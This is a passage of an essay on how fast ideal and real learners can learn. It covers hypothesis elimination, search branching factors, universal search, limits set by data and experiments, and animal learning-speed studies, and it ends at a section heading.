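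In the comments on *Einstein's Speed*, a reader noted that one of the main reasons Einstein came back to the right equations was that the wrong ones predicted only half the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Another reader added that Einstein's prediction for the bending of starlight was also wrong for years, so a successful eclipse expedition during that time would have contradicted him. Yudkowsky accepted the first reader's correction and wrote that Einstein "wasn't even close to being a Bayesian superintelligence". In later life Einstein often claimed that he had simply chosen the most natural equations mathematically, but according to Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, what he wrote at the time doesn't match that account.

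Einstein reduced a vast number of possible theories to a few by reasoning from known laws, which is the part of Yudkowsky's argument that matters for learning speed. He then eliminated the correct theory by mistake and lost about two and a half years. The calculations that follow assume that a learner never rules out the correct hypothesis, and they leave out noisy data, missing data and slow experiments.

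### When each step removes a share of the candidates

Suppose a learner starts with N hypotheses, and a share q of them survives each step. After one step qN are left, after two steps q²N, and after t steps qᵗN. The learner is finished when this number falls to 1, which happens after

t = ln N / ln(1/q)

steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a million hypotheses, a learner who eliminates half of them at each step (q = 0.5) needs 20 steps. A learner who eliminates only a tenth (q = 0.9) needs 132.

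| Hypotheses at the start | Steps at q = 0.5 | Steps at q = 0.9 | Candidates the slower learner still has when the faster one finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 66 | 349 |
| 1 million | 20 | 132 | 122,000 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 197 | 42 million |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 263 | 15 billion |

The last column shows that after 20 steps on the million-hypothesis problem, the faster learner has the answer and the slower one still has about 122,000 candidates. The slower learner also gets there eventually, and it takes about 6.6 times as long whether the search starts with a thousand hypotheses or a trillion. Both finishing times are proportional to ln N, so N cancels when we divide one by the other. The 6.6 is the ratio of the evidence each learner gets from a step, which is 1 bit for the faster and 0.15 bits for the slower.

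A modest lead in elimination speed therefore gives a modest lead in finishing time. A learner with a surviving share of 0.55 instead of 0.5 takes only 16 per cent longer. Shares close to 1 can be misleading, because 0.99 and 0.999 look almost equal, but a learner with a share of 0.99 eliminates ten times as large a share of the remaining hypotheses at each step and finishes in about a tenth of the time. This tenfold lead in elimination speed is present from the first step and doesn't grow during the search.

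A deadline changes this. If both learners must answer after 20 steps, the faster one is right and the slower one has to guess among 122,000 candidates. Finishing 112 steps earlier might decide a race for a patent, but it hardly matters for two students who have all term to learn the material.

The lead can also grow with the size of the problem if one learner removes a share of the candidates at each step and the other removes a fixed number. The inattentive baker ruled out only one oven setting with each failed loaf, so with sixteen settings he was at worst about four times as slow as the attentive baker. With a million settings, he would need up to 999,999 loaves and she would need 20, making him at worst about 50,000 times as slow.

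She can do this only because the oven gives her useful evidence. If a combination lock opens at the right number and otherwise does nothing, each failed attempt rules out just one combination, no matter who is trying. Attentiveness would not help, and a person could do better only by knowing something about the combination in advance.

The formula also assumes a complete list of hypotheses that all start out equally likely. One commenter on *Einstein's Speed* says the detective game Clue has 324 possible solutions, so a player who eliminated half of them each turn would solve it in 9 turns. The commenter contrasts Clue with Zendo, in which players try to work out another person's rule from examples. A Zendo player can't list every possible rule, so a large part of the skill is thinking of the right one.

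### When the searcher has to try every option

In many problems the answer is a sequence of steps, such as a proof, a plan or a way out of a maze. If a searcher has to try b options at each step and the solution is d steps long, there are bᵈ sequences to examine. The number b is the effective branching factor, the average number of options left at each step after the searcher discards those it recognises as useless.

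Suppose one searcher has to try three options at each step, and a slightly better searcher can rule out one of the three without trying it.

| Depth of the solution | Sequences with b = 3 | Sequences with b = 2 | Factor saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,000 | 1,000 | 58 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1 million | 3,300 |
| 40 | 12 billion billion | 1.1 trillion | 11 million |

The factor saved is (3/2)ᵈ, where d is the number of steps, so each extra step multiplies it by 1.5. Even a small advantage becomes large if the solution is long enough. A searcher that discards one option in ten at each step saves a factor of 2.9 at depth 10 and 38,000 at depth 100.

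In repeated elimination, the attentive baker spends time on each loaf, and one loaf can rule out half a million settings at once, whereas a searcher in a maze spends time on every route it has not ruled out, because it has to walk down them one by one. For example, slow elimination leaves 122,000 candidates after 20 steps. Finishing the search takes 112 more steps if each observation tests all the remaining candidates together, but up to 122,000 if each candidate needs its own test.

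Small advantages therefore compound when a learner must examine the surviving candidates separately and its advantage applies again at every step of a long solution.

The advantage looks much smaller if we compare how deep each searcher gets in the same time. If each can check a billion sequences, the searcher with three options per step reaches depth 18, and the one with two reaches depth 29. However many sequences they can check, the second gets only about 1.6 times as deep. Extra computing power also adds little depth. A machine that runs a thousand times faster gets about six steps further when b is 3, or ten when b is 2. The better searcher can therefore be thousands of times better when measured by the time it takes to solve a given problem, but only about 1.6 times better when measured by the depth of the hardest problem it can solve in a given time.

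Real searchers try the options that seem promising first, and rarely discard the others outright. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) describes a search method that works this way. The number of steps it takes is at most about twice the length of the solution divided by the probability the searcher assigns to that solution. If the searcher gives the right option a probability p at every step, a solution of d steps has a probability of pᵈ, so this limit is proportional to d/pᵈ, and 1/p acts like a branching factor. For a solution of 20 steps, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the limit by a factor of about 127,000.

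Dividing by the probability also corrects for lucky guesses. Achille and Soatto consider a search for a string of n bits, where a program can check only complete guesses. The program might guess the first five bits and then try every possibility for the rest. If the guess is right, it finishes 32 times sooner, but that happens only one time in 32, so guessing saves no time overall. Similarly, a theorist who correctly guesses the last ten bits of a theory looks brilliant only if we ignore the thousand or so others who guessed differently.

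### How pruning works in chess

Chess programs provide a real example of a lower effective branching factor. A program that looks ahead has to examine its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It assumes the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program.

Suppose a chess program has examined one move fully and found that it leads to an equal position. It starts on a second move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins the program's queen. The program can skip the other replies, because this one already makes the second move worse than the first. This method, alpha-beta pruning, always finds a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would choose.

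A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, gives 35⁶ or about 1.8 billion final positions. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning needs to look at only 35³ + 35³ − 1 of them, or about 86,000. This roughly halves the exponent, which is equivalent to reducing the branching factor from 35 to its square root, about 6. The program can instead use the time saved to look almost twice as far ahead.

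The program saves the most work when it examines the strongest move first in every position. If it always starts with the weakest, it saves none, because no later move is worse than those it has already examined. Two programs with identical pruning rules can therefore differ in speed by a factor of thousands because one is better at choosing which moves to try first.

### Searching through every possible program

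A searcher could also look for a method of solving the problem instead of the solution itself. In the 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a way to do this that works for any problem whose answers can be checked. *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains it by starting with two methods, when nobody knows which is faster. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as the faster method would take alone.

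Levin's universal search extends this to all possible programs. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a share of 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, so short programs run faster than long ones. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it, and continues if it is wrong. If A is the best program for the problem, the universal search finds the solution within a time of

T(search) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T(A)

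apart from the overhead of running one program inside another. This is a remarkable guarantee. The factor 2^ℓ(A) depends only on the length of the best program, and stays the same however large or difficult the particular problem is. A method that begins with no knowledge of chess, proofs or mazes is slower than the best specialist by only a constant factor.

However, the constant is enormous. Suppose the best program takes one second to run. The universal search then takes up to 17 minutes if that program is 10 bits long, 12 days if it is 20 bits, 34 years if it is 30 bits, and about 35,000 years if it is 40 bits. Useful programs are usually thousands of bits long, so nobody can use the method in this form.

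### What ten useful bits are worth

The bound also implies that a learner halves its search each time it shortens the description of the right method by one bit. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this theory, realised in the 1980s that experience can shorten these descriptions. If earlier solutions often used the same piece of code, the learner can give that code a short name, so that later solutions using it have shorter descriptions and the search reaches them sooner. Achille and Soatto compare this to mathematicians naming a sequence of steps that keeps appearing in proofs, which also makes them more likely to try it again.

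Achille and Soatto turn this into a theorem. Let h be the sequence of steps that solves a new task, T its length, and ℓ(h) the number of bits the learner needs to describe it. The search takes a time of 2^ℓ(h) × T. After the learner has studied past data D, the description shrinks to ℓ(h|D) bits. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D))

The difference in the exponent is the information that the past data and the solution share, so the logarithm of the best possible speed-up equals this information. Ten useful bits make the search 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times faster. Achille and Soatto point out that a few words of advice in a prompt, such as the name of a suitable technique, could supply ten bits.

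The proof takes one line of algebra, as the paper acknowledges, because its definition of time already connects time to description length. The theorem is best understood as a way to measure knowledge and computing power in the same unit. Doubling a computer's speed is worth one bit, and so is a fact that halves the search. Only relevant facts count, so a learner could store a billion bits about the weather without getting any faster at chess.

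Counting in bits helps with a disagreement about Einstein. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that a simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster would deserve to be called superintelligent in theoretical physics. 4gravitons doubts it, because of those decades of fruitless work. A thousandfold speed-up lets a search reach theories whose descriptions are about ten bits longer in the same time. Suppose the next correct theory takes 60 bits to describe in Einstein's preferred terms, but only 30 in the terms of a physicist with a different background. The sped-up Einstein would still take about a million times as long as the other physicist working at normal speed.

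The blogger thinks Aaronson's conclusion still holds if the computer simulates a population of scientists. Over a century, many physicists together found the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, which Einstein alone would not have found in the same time. A population includes people with many different priors, and one of those priors may happen to fit the problem.

How much experience can speed up a learner depends on the process that generates its tasks. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the complexity of that process. If a short set of rules generates every task, a learner soon knows all the rules, and further data cannot make it faster. They also consider tasks drawn with the kind of weighting that Legg and Hutter used, which favours simple tasks. Past solutions would then almost never have much in common with new ones, so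 a learner would gain very little from experience.

In human language, by contrast, studies suggest that the information one stretch of text shares with the next seems to keep growing as both get longer. Achille and Soatto assume that the same is true of problems and their solutions. On that assumption, the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up grows roughly as the length of the solution to the power 0.8. Problems with long solutions would then gain far more from learning than problems with short ones, as they do in the table of branching factors. This seems plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from text and not from measurements of how long problems take to solve.

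### The need to check answers, and "savants"

These results hold only if the searcher can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run code against tests, and software can check every line of a formal proof. Achille and Soatto call this restriction "admittedly narrow", because most real problems also require a learner to find out from data what counts as a good answer. For example, Einstein could check at his desk whether general relativity gave the right orbit for Mercury, but testing its prediction about the bending of starlight required an eclipse. Producing a thousand plausible theories in a second doesn't help much if each one takes years to check.

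When a problem has better and worse answers, it is also harder to know when to stop searching. A searcher that has found a good delivery route may not know whether a better one exists. It has to predict whether further searching is worthwhile, and Achille and Soatto note that it must learn to make such predictions too.

Achille and Soatto also warn that a system can get every answer right without having learned anything. Suppose brute force would solve a problem in about a trillion (2⁴⁰) steps. A system allowed only a thousand steps must have learned about 30 useful bits to solve it in time. One allowed a billion steps needs about 10, and one allowed a trillion needs none. Achille and Soatto call systems of the last kind "savants". They expect that if training rewards only correct answers, making models larger and giving them more time could eventually reduce what the models learn. They propose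 penalising time during training and judging systems by their success per unit of time or computing.

This is a prediction from theory, and they have no experiment that shows a model becoming a savant. It also applies only to problems short enough for brute force. If a solution has 100 steps with three options at each, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences, too many for any computer to try. The warning matters more for comparing scores. Two systems that both solve every problem on a benchmark look equal, even if one had to search a billion times as many possibilities.

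### Whether only more-than-polynomial gaps count

Some people who write about ideal reasoners would ignore most differences in speed. One program might be twice as fast as another only because its programming language has a quick built-in routine for multiplying tables of numbers, or because somebody worked out its first few steps in advance. Nobody would call it more intelligent for that. These writers suggest treating two programs as equals unless one would need more than a polynomial increase in computing to match the other, meaning more than any fixed power, such as the square or cube, of what the other uses.

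The examples in this section show how strict that standard is. In the table, x is the time that the better method takes.

| Better method | Worse method | Time the worse method needs | More than polynomial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating half at each step | Eliminating a tenth at each step | 6.6x | No |
| Two options per step | Three options per step | x to the power 1.6 | No |
| Alpha-beta pruning at its best | Full search in chess | about x²/4 | No |
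| A specialist program of 40 bits | Universal search | up to about a trillion times x | No |
| Eliminating half at each step | Eliminating one at a time | about 2ˣ | Yes |

The standard correctly excludes the fast multiplication routine, but it also excludes an 11-million-fold saving at depth 40. It even counts universal search, which might take 35,000 years, as equal to a program that finishes in one second. The proposal is therefore too strict as a general test of intelligence, because such factors matter when comparing minds that have to answer within a lifetime. A theorist can reasonably ignore them when studying what is possible with unlimited computing.

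A single idea can produce a gap that does pass the test. Suppose a driver wants the shortest route between opposite corners of a town, going only east or south on a grid of 20 by 20 blocks of unequal length. There are about 138 billion routes to compare. But the shortest route to any junction must come through the junction just to the west or just to the north. The driver can therefore work out the shortest distance to each of the 441 junctions in turn, using the distances already found for those neighbours, without listing the routes. As the town gets larger, the time needed to compare every route grows exponentially, while the time needed to work junction by junction grows only in proportion to the number of junctions.

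No realistic increase in thinking speed would let someone who lists routes keep up with someone who knows this method. But we can infer little from this gap about how much their minds differ, because the person listing routes could learn the method from a textbook in an afternoon.

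## What limits the speed of learning

The formulas for repeated elimination assume that each step immediately brings a correct, relevant observation, and that the right answer is among the candidates. Each assumption often fails, and each failure limits how far the best possible learner could get ahead of an ordinary one.

### How much a few frames of video contain

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average IQ on Earth is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so each supplies one bit. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. Researchers notice that the bits form a grid and spend ten years analysing it. The two main explanations that survive are that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space,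 or that it is the code for a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes according to simple rules. When a second grid starts to arrive, its first 128 bits are enough to discredit the leading automaton theories. A third grid, another ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate. By the fifth, the physicists see almost exactly what they expected.

Yudkowsky argues that people learn far less from data than they could. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one.

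He accepts that data contain limited information. On average, each additional bit can remove at most half of the remaining probability. But this limit is very high. Twenty-seven bits are enough to identify one hypothesis among 100 million, so a frame of four million bits could in principle identify one among so many that their number has more than a million digits.

Yudkowsky also mentions two tighter limits. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit that is unrelated to some quantity gives no information about it. A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that problems of this kind rule out the inference from the falling apple. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on shows almost nothing. Similarly, once twenty frames have established that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds very little.

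Constant acceleration also has many possible explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. The video even seems to count against it, because two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. This force would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder.

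General relativity is even harder to infer from webcam frames of a falling apple. Its predictions for the apple are so close to Newton's that no webcam could measure the difference. The frames are therefore about equally probable under both theories, and even three million of them would give almost no information about which is right. Any preference between the two has to come from the learner's prior.

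titotal makes a convincing case that a few frames cannot establish either theory. But that is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's wording requires, and titotal acknowledges that the passage has a weaker reading. A mind that already knew the mathematics of curved space could put general relativity on a very long list of possibilities. This weaker claim is plausible but much less impressive, since the list would also include the spaceship. The story itself is not evidence that people could learn so much from so little, because Yudkowsky decided that his physicists would succeed.

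### What anyone can work out from the data

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes between what data imply and what anyone can compute from them. If someone with three siblings tells you only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third, because the data do not contain the answer. Data can also contain an answer that is hard to compute, such as the shortest round trip through all the cities on a map. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible round trips through 25 cities, far too many to check one by one. Better methods are much faster, but nobody knows one that is fast for every map.

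The essay argues that learning from scratch is more like the problem with the map. A child, for example, first multiplies by repeated addition, then memorises the multiplication table, and then uses it to multiply longer numbers. Learners can skip steps only by reusing knowledge they already have, and a mind that starts with none has nothing to reuse. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't a proof. The essay concedes that nobody has defined "discovering gravity" precisely enough to count the steps, and that there might turn out to be few of them.

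A commenter objects that AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, could start from the rules of chess or Go and reach superhuman strength in an afternoon. The essay's author replies that playing millions of games takes a great deal of processing, so AlphaZero learned quickly in elapsed time but slowly per game played. Another commenter agrees that limits exist but thinks they are surprisingly high compared with human performance. He notes that machines also have a limit on how fast they can multiply, yet he wouldn't bet on all of humanity to multiply faster than a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981.

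### Observations that are sometimes wrong

With a million oven settings to choose from, the attentive baker needs 20 bits, or 20 loaves if she can see for herself whether each one burned. Now suppose she relies on an assistant who gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If a yes-or-no report is wrong with probability p, it carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. With p = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.33 − 0.14, or about 0.53 bits. One wrong report in ten destroys nearly half the information, because the baker doesn't know which one is wrong. To be almost certain of the setting, she needs at least 20/0.53, or about 38, loaves.

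| Reports that are wrong | Most bits per report | Fewest loaves for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 22 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 689 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

A baker who believes every report will still finish after 20 loaves, but she will find the right setting only if all 20 reports are correct, which has a chance of 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. If she bakes five loaves at each setting she tries and goes with the majority of the reports, her chance rises to 84 per cent, but she uses 100 loaves. A more intelligent baker with the same starting knowledge could do as well with perhaps a third as many loaves, by choosing settings that also check earlier reports. No baker could do as well with ten loaves, because ten reports carry only about five bits.

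Repetition helps only when the errors are independent. If the assistant mistakes every dark loaf for a burnt one, asking him again will produce the same mistake. titotal raises this problem with the apples. Averaging over a vast number of videos could cancel out random gusts of wind, but two apples side by side could also change the flow of air in a way that pushes them slightly together every time, and more video would not separate this push from their gravitational attraction. To measure the attraction between balls in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specialised balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

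### Waiting for experiments

Somebody has to build equipment like Cavendish's and then wait for the result. Suppose that experiments nobody can hurry take up a share e of a project's time, and thinking takes up the rest. Thinking s times faster then makes the whole project faster by a factor of

1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

If experiments take up half of a project's time, thinking 100 times faster makes the project about 1.98 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. If experiments take up a tenth of the time, thinking 100 times faster makes the project about 9.2 times faster. If they take up nine-tenths, it makes the project only about 1.1 times faster.

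*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a much more dramatic picture. It calculates that an AI scientist working a million times faster than a human could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, and 250,000 years in three months. These figures make sense for pure mathematics. But in a ten-year project that is half experiments, the same speed-up would shorten the thinking from five years to less than three minutes and still leave five years of experiments. MIRI acknowledges in a footnote that if a breakthrough requires a massive particle accelerator, building it may be a more important limit than the AI's thinking speed.

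The size of this limit varies between fields. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one participant imagines people who are ten times faster, to whom physics would seem ten times slower. For them, a day would last 240 hours, and crops would take ten times as long to grow and metal ten times as long to smelt, but email would work almost as well as before. By this reasoning, a programmer whose tests finish in seconds would gain far more from faster thinking than a plant breeder who has to wait for the harvest.

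The formula also assumes that the faster thinker needs the same experiments. A better learner might choose more informative ones, or run several at once. If it needed only half as many in the example, the project would be 3.9 times faster instead of 1.98 times. When experiments are slow, needing fewer observations speeds up a project much more than thinking faster does. titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same information, but holds that it would still have needed the experiments.

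### When the right hypothesis is missing

If the baker's bread fails because her yeast is dead, none of the sixteen settings on her original oven will fix it. The better she is at eliminating settings, the sooner she will rule them all out, and she might then look for another cause. But if her assistant is unreliable, some setting will probably look better than the rest, and she may settle on it.

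A hypothesis that starts with a probability of one in a million needs about 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds. No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, and much the same is true of one the learner never thinks of.

A commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* suggests that a superintelligence could avoid this by keeping millions of hypotheses in memory and acting on all of them, weighted by probability. The commenter also notes that each extra hypothesis adds computation to every decision. The author replies that the hypotheses must first be constructed, which takes processing too. Yudkowsky's ideal, Solomonoff induction, covers every computable hypothesis, as AIXI does, but it would need infinite computing power, so any real learner has to leave out most hypotheses.

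Learners can still extend their lists of possible answers before any data arrive. Yudkowsky points out that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them. He argues that people who had never seen a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene would still have thought of the possibility, because their mathematicians would have invented projections. Thinking faster does help here, since mathematics doesn't require waiting for a physical process to finish. But a longer list may still lack the right answer, and the learner can't tell in advance from the data how much longer it needs to be.

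### Whether a faster machine only saves time

MIRI's calculation was part of a reply to *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Davis objects to the idea that making a human-level machine faster and bigger would be enough to make it superintelligent. He writes that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, he argues, A can do anything B can do if its users wait ten times as long.

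This is correct if both machines run the same program, have enough memory and face no deadline. But many tasks have a deadline. A driver who takes ten times as long to notice a child in the road cannot make up for it by taking more time. MIRI replies to Davis that the ability to save time is exactly what worries Bostrom.

Competition creates deadlines too. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* imagines a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster, and predicts that the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it. That is probably too strong, since the company would still have to wait for suppliers and customers. If the potion leaked and every company had it, they would all work faster but none would have a lead.

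A deadline determines which tasks only the faster machine can finish. If both of Davis's machines have 40 years, only B can finish the tasks that take it between 4 and 40 years. A can also finish those that take B less than 4 years, and neither can finish those that take B more than 40.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Bostrom describes a "quality superintelligence" as well as one based on speed. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5* explains that it could do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Bostrom compares this difference to the one between humans and other animals.

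One participant in that discussion asks whether the distinction is real. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could carry out the steps of any computer program, so a quality superintelligence might be equivalent to an extremely fast human. One answer is that the person would have to know which program to run. Another participant imagines giving a monkey an extremely fast computer. The monkey would know it wanted unlimited bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them.

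People also make mistakes. Someone who gets 5 per cent of steps wrong has only a 0.6 per cent chance of completing a calculation of 100 steps without an error. Careful checking can fix this, but it takes more steps.

Another participant replies that speed and quality improve performance in different ways. Making a method 10 per cent faster makes every task 10 per cent faster, while finding a better method can suddenly make a particular task feasible and leave others unchanged. This distinction is useful, but it describes improvements more clearly than minds. A mind could achieve the same sudden jump by searching for a better method for a long time, so enough speed may eventually produce quality. Bostrom similarly thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the others.

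### When waiting becomes impossible

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that some differences in degree are so large that we have to treat them as differences in kind. One of his examples is the difference between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it. A smaller difference, such as that between ten seconds and twenty, seems to be a matter for engineers.

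Another concerns proofs. Suppose a computer has to find a proof 1,000 bits long and checks a billion candidates per second. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so checking them all would take more than 10²⁸⁴ years. Aaronson writes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished. A method whose number of steps was the square of the proof's length would need only a million steps, which the same computer could do in a thousandth of a second. The logician Kurt Gödel raised the possibility of such a method in a 1956 letter. Nobody has proved that it cannot exist, though nearly all specialists assume that it doesn't.

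A computer using the slow method could match one using the fast method only if its users waited 10²⁸⁴ years, so Davis's argument is no help here. But a faster processor would not create such a gap either, since a computer a million times as fast would still need more than 10²⁷⁸ years to check every candidate. The gap comes from the method, and speed matters only if it helps a mind find a better method.

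Aaronson also shows how the polynomial standard can mislead. He imagines two methods, one needing 1.00000001ⁿ steps for a problem of size n and the other n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The first is exponential and the second polynomial, but when n is a million, the first takes about one step and the second takes 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such cases are uncommon, but the time each mind needs for the problems it actually faces is still what matters.

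A difference in speed becomes a difference in ability when the slower mind would need more time than it has. If the faster mind has a tenfold lead, this happens only for tasks near the limit of what it can finish, but if the gap grows exponentially with problem size, it happens for nearly every large problem. A slower mind that never considers the right hypothesis would fail even with unlimited time.

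## Learning speed compared across animals and students

The attentive baker learned faster than her rival with one kind of oven, but we can't tell from this whether she would also learn chess or Chinese faster. For more than a century, psychologists have timed how quickly animals and people learn. If the same learners were fastest on every task, learning speed would give the single ranking that test scores do not.

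### The ladder of nature

The usual measure of learning speed in animals is trials to criterion, the number of attempts an animal needs to reach a fixed standard, such as nine correct choices out of ten. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists expected animals to need fewer trials the higher they stood on the ladder of nature, a ranking of living things that goes back to Aristotle.

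In the 1960s the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman compared species on reversal problems. In these problems, an animal gets food for choosing the left side until it does so reliably, then for choosing the right, then the left again. Rats made fewer errors with each reversal, but his fish did not improve. He classified behaviour as "ratlike" or "fishlike", but some species showed both kinds. Turtles behaved like rats on problems about places and like fish on visual problems. Pigeons behaved like fish only in an experiment where each choice had some probability of reward.

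In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that comparative psychology had no real theory because it still ranked animals on a ladder. Dewey (2007), in an online psychology textbook, explains their reasoning with the series rat, cat, monkey, human. Cats did not descend from rats, nor monkeys from cats, so there is no reason to expect their minds to form a smooth progression in which a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat.

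This removes the main reason for expecting a ladder, but a ranking could still exist. We can rank rats, cats and monkeys by weight, for example, even though none of them is descended from another. Greenberg, a psychologist at Wichita State University, replied to Hodos and Campbell that evolution does bring improvement, as shown by complexity, and defended a modified ladder of levels of organisation. Experiments are needed to show whether learning speed follows any such order.

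### Monkeys that learned how to learn

The American psychologist Harry Harlow published the best-known of these experiments in 1949. A monkey saw two objects that differed in colour, shape and size, and found food under one of them. The food stayed with the same object, which changed sides at random. After some trials, Harlow started a new problem by replacing both objects. His eight monkeys worked through more than 300 problems.

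The monkey can only guess on the first trial of a problem. With two objects, the result of that guess provides the one bit of information needed to solve the problem, since an empty dish means the food is under the other object. An ideal learner would therefore always be right on the second trial. Harlow's monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial of the early problems, but by the end they were right more than 95 per cent of the time. Harlow called what they had acquired a learning set.

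The same monkey learned its first problem slowly and its three-hundredth almost perfectly. It improved because it had stopped considering useless hypotheses, such as "the food is always on the left", and so had a better prior, not because its brain had improved as an organ. The number of trials an animal needs to learn a single problem therefore depends on both its experience and its innate ability.

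By the mid-1960s, psychologists had compared how quickly several species acquire learning sets. Rhesus monkeys improved fastest, followed by squirrel monkeys and then cats, while rats barely improved at all. This order seemed to closely match the supposed ladder of intelligence among species. However, the problems were visual, and rats have poor eyesight. When Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz gave rats pairs of smells in 1974, the rats formed learning sets quickly. Dolphins likewise did badly on visual problems and very well with sounds. The order of the species had depended heavily on which sense the experimenter chose.

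### When bees learn faster than infants

In comparisons by the psychologist W. F. Angermeier, honeybees learned some rewarded tasks in fewer trials than human infants. In *What is comparable in comparative cognition?*, Chittka, Rossiter and colleagues discuss such comparisons and warn that the same visible ability may depend on entirely different neural circuits in different species.

Bees learn quickly in one standard experiment. An experimenter holds a bee in a small tube, releases a scent and touches the bee's antennae with sugar water, which makes it extend its tongue. After one to three pairings, most bees extend their tongues to the scent alone. Bees live by finding out which flowers currently have nectar, so evolution has given them an excellent prior for this problem. An infant has to work out that a scent or a movement matters at all, among everything else in the room. The infant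 also may not be hungry, and experimenters can't withhold food from it as they can from a bee.

The count is therefore good evidence that bees learn this association quickly, but very poor evidence that they are more intelligent than babies. Bees can also solve apparently harder problems in an easier way. Researchers had trained honeybees to distinguish patterns by whether one shape was above or below another, a task that psychologists regard as learning a spatial concept when primates do it. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, filmed the bees in flight. The bees made stereotyped movements and inspected the parts of a pattern one after another, so they could choose correctly without any concept of "above". A bee and a monkey that need the same number of trials may therefore have learned different things.

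### Macphail's null hypothesis

Based on results like these, the British psychologist Euan Macphail proposed in the 1980s that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in degree or in kind. A goldfish, a pigeon and a chimpanzee may need very different numbers of trials to learn a task, but Macphail thought differences in perception, movement and motivation could explain this. He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to language.

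Macphail called this a null hypothesis, meaning a claim to hold until evidence refutes it. The history of the field gave him some support. For instance, Bitterman's fish had failed to improve on reversal problems, but later experimenters found conditions in which fish did.

Critics replied that nothing could refute the hypothesis, since a defender can always suggest that the animal that did worse was less hungry or saw less well. Bitterman had proposed a partial answer, which is to repeat the experiment at many levels of hunger, reward and difficulty. If one species does worse at every level of hunger, hunger is a poor explanation. This method works for any factor researchers think to vary, but it cannot rule out factors nobody has tested.

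Some later evidence counts against Macphail's claim. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined many studies of primates and found that some groups, particularly the great apes, tended to do better across several kinds of test. No group seemed to be especially good at just one kind. We would expect this if primates differ in a general ability, but the tests may also have favored great apes, because people designed them and great apes have the hands and eyes most like ours. Macphail's claim is probably false for primates, but it is much harder to say whether it is false for a goldfish and a pigeon, because few tests suit both.

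Comparisons within a species avoid most of these problems because the animals have the same senses and limbs. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including a maze and learning to avoid an unpleasant stimulus. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly too, and the first factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. With five tasks, this implies an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.2. Of two mice picked at random, the one that learned one task faster would also learn another faster about 57 per cent of the time.

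The results for bees are less consistent. Bumblebees that were good at telling a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one also tended to learn well when the two were swapped. But studies disagree about whether bumblebees that learn colours quickly also learn smells quickly. In honeybees, how quickly they learned smells for a reward was unrelated to how quickly they learned smells to avoid a punishment.

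### Separating a student's start from a student's speed

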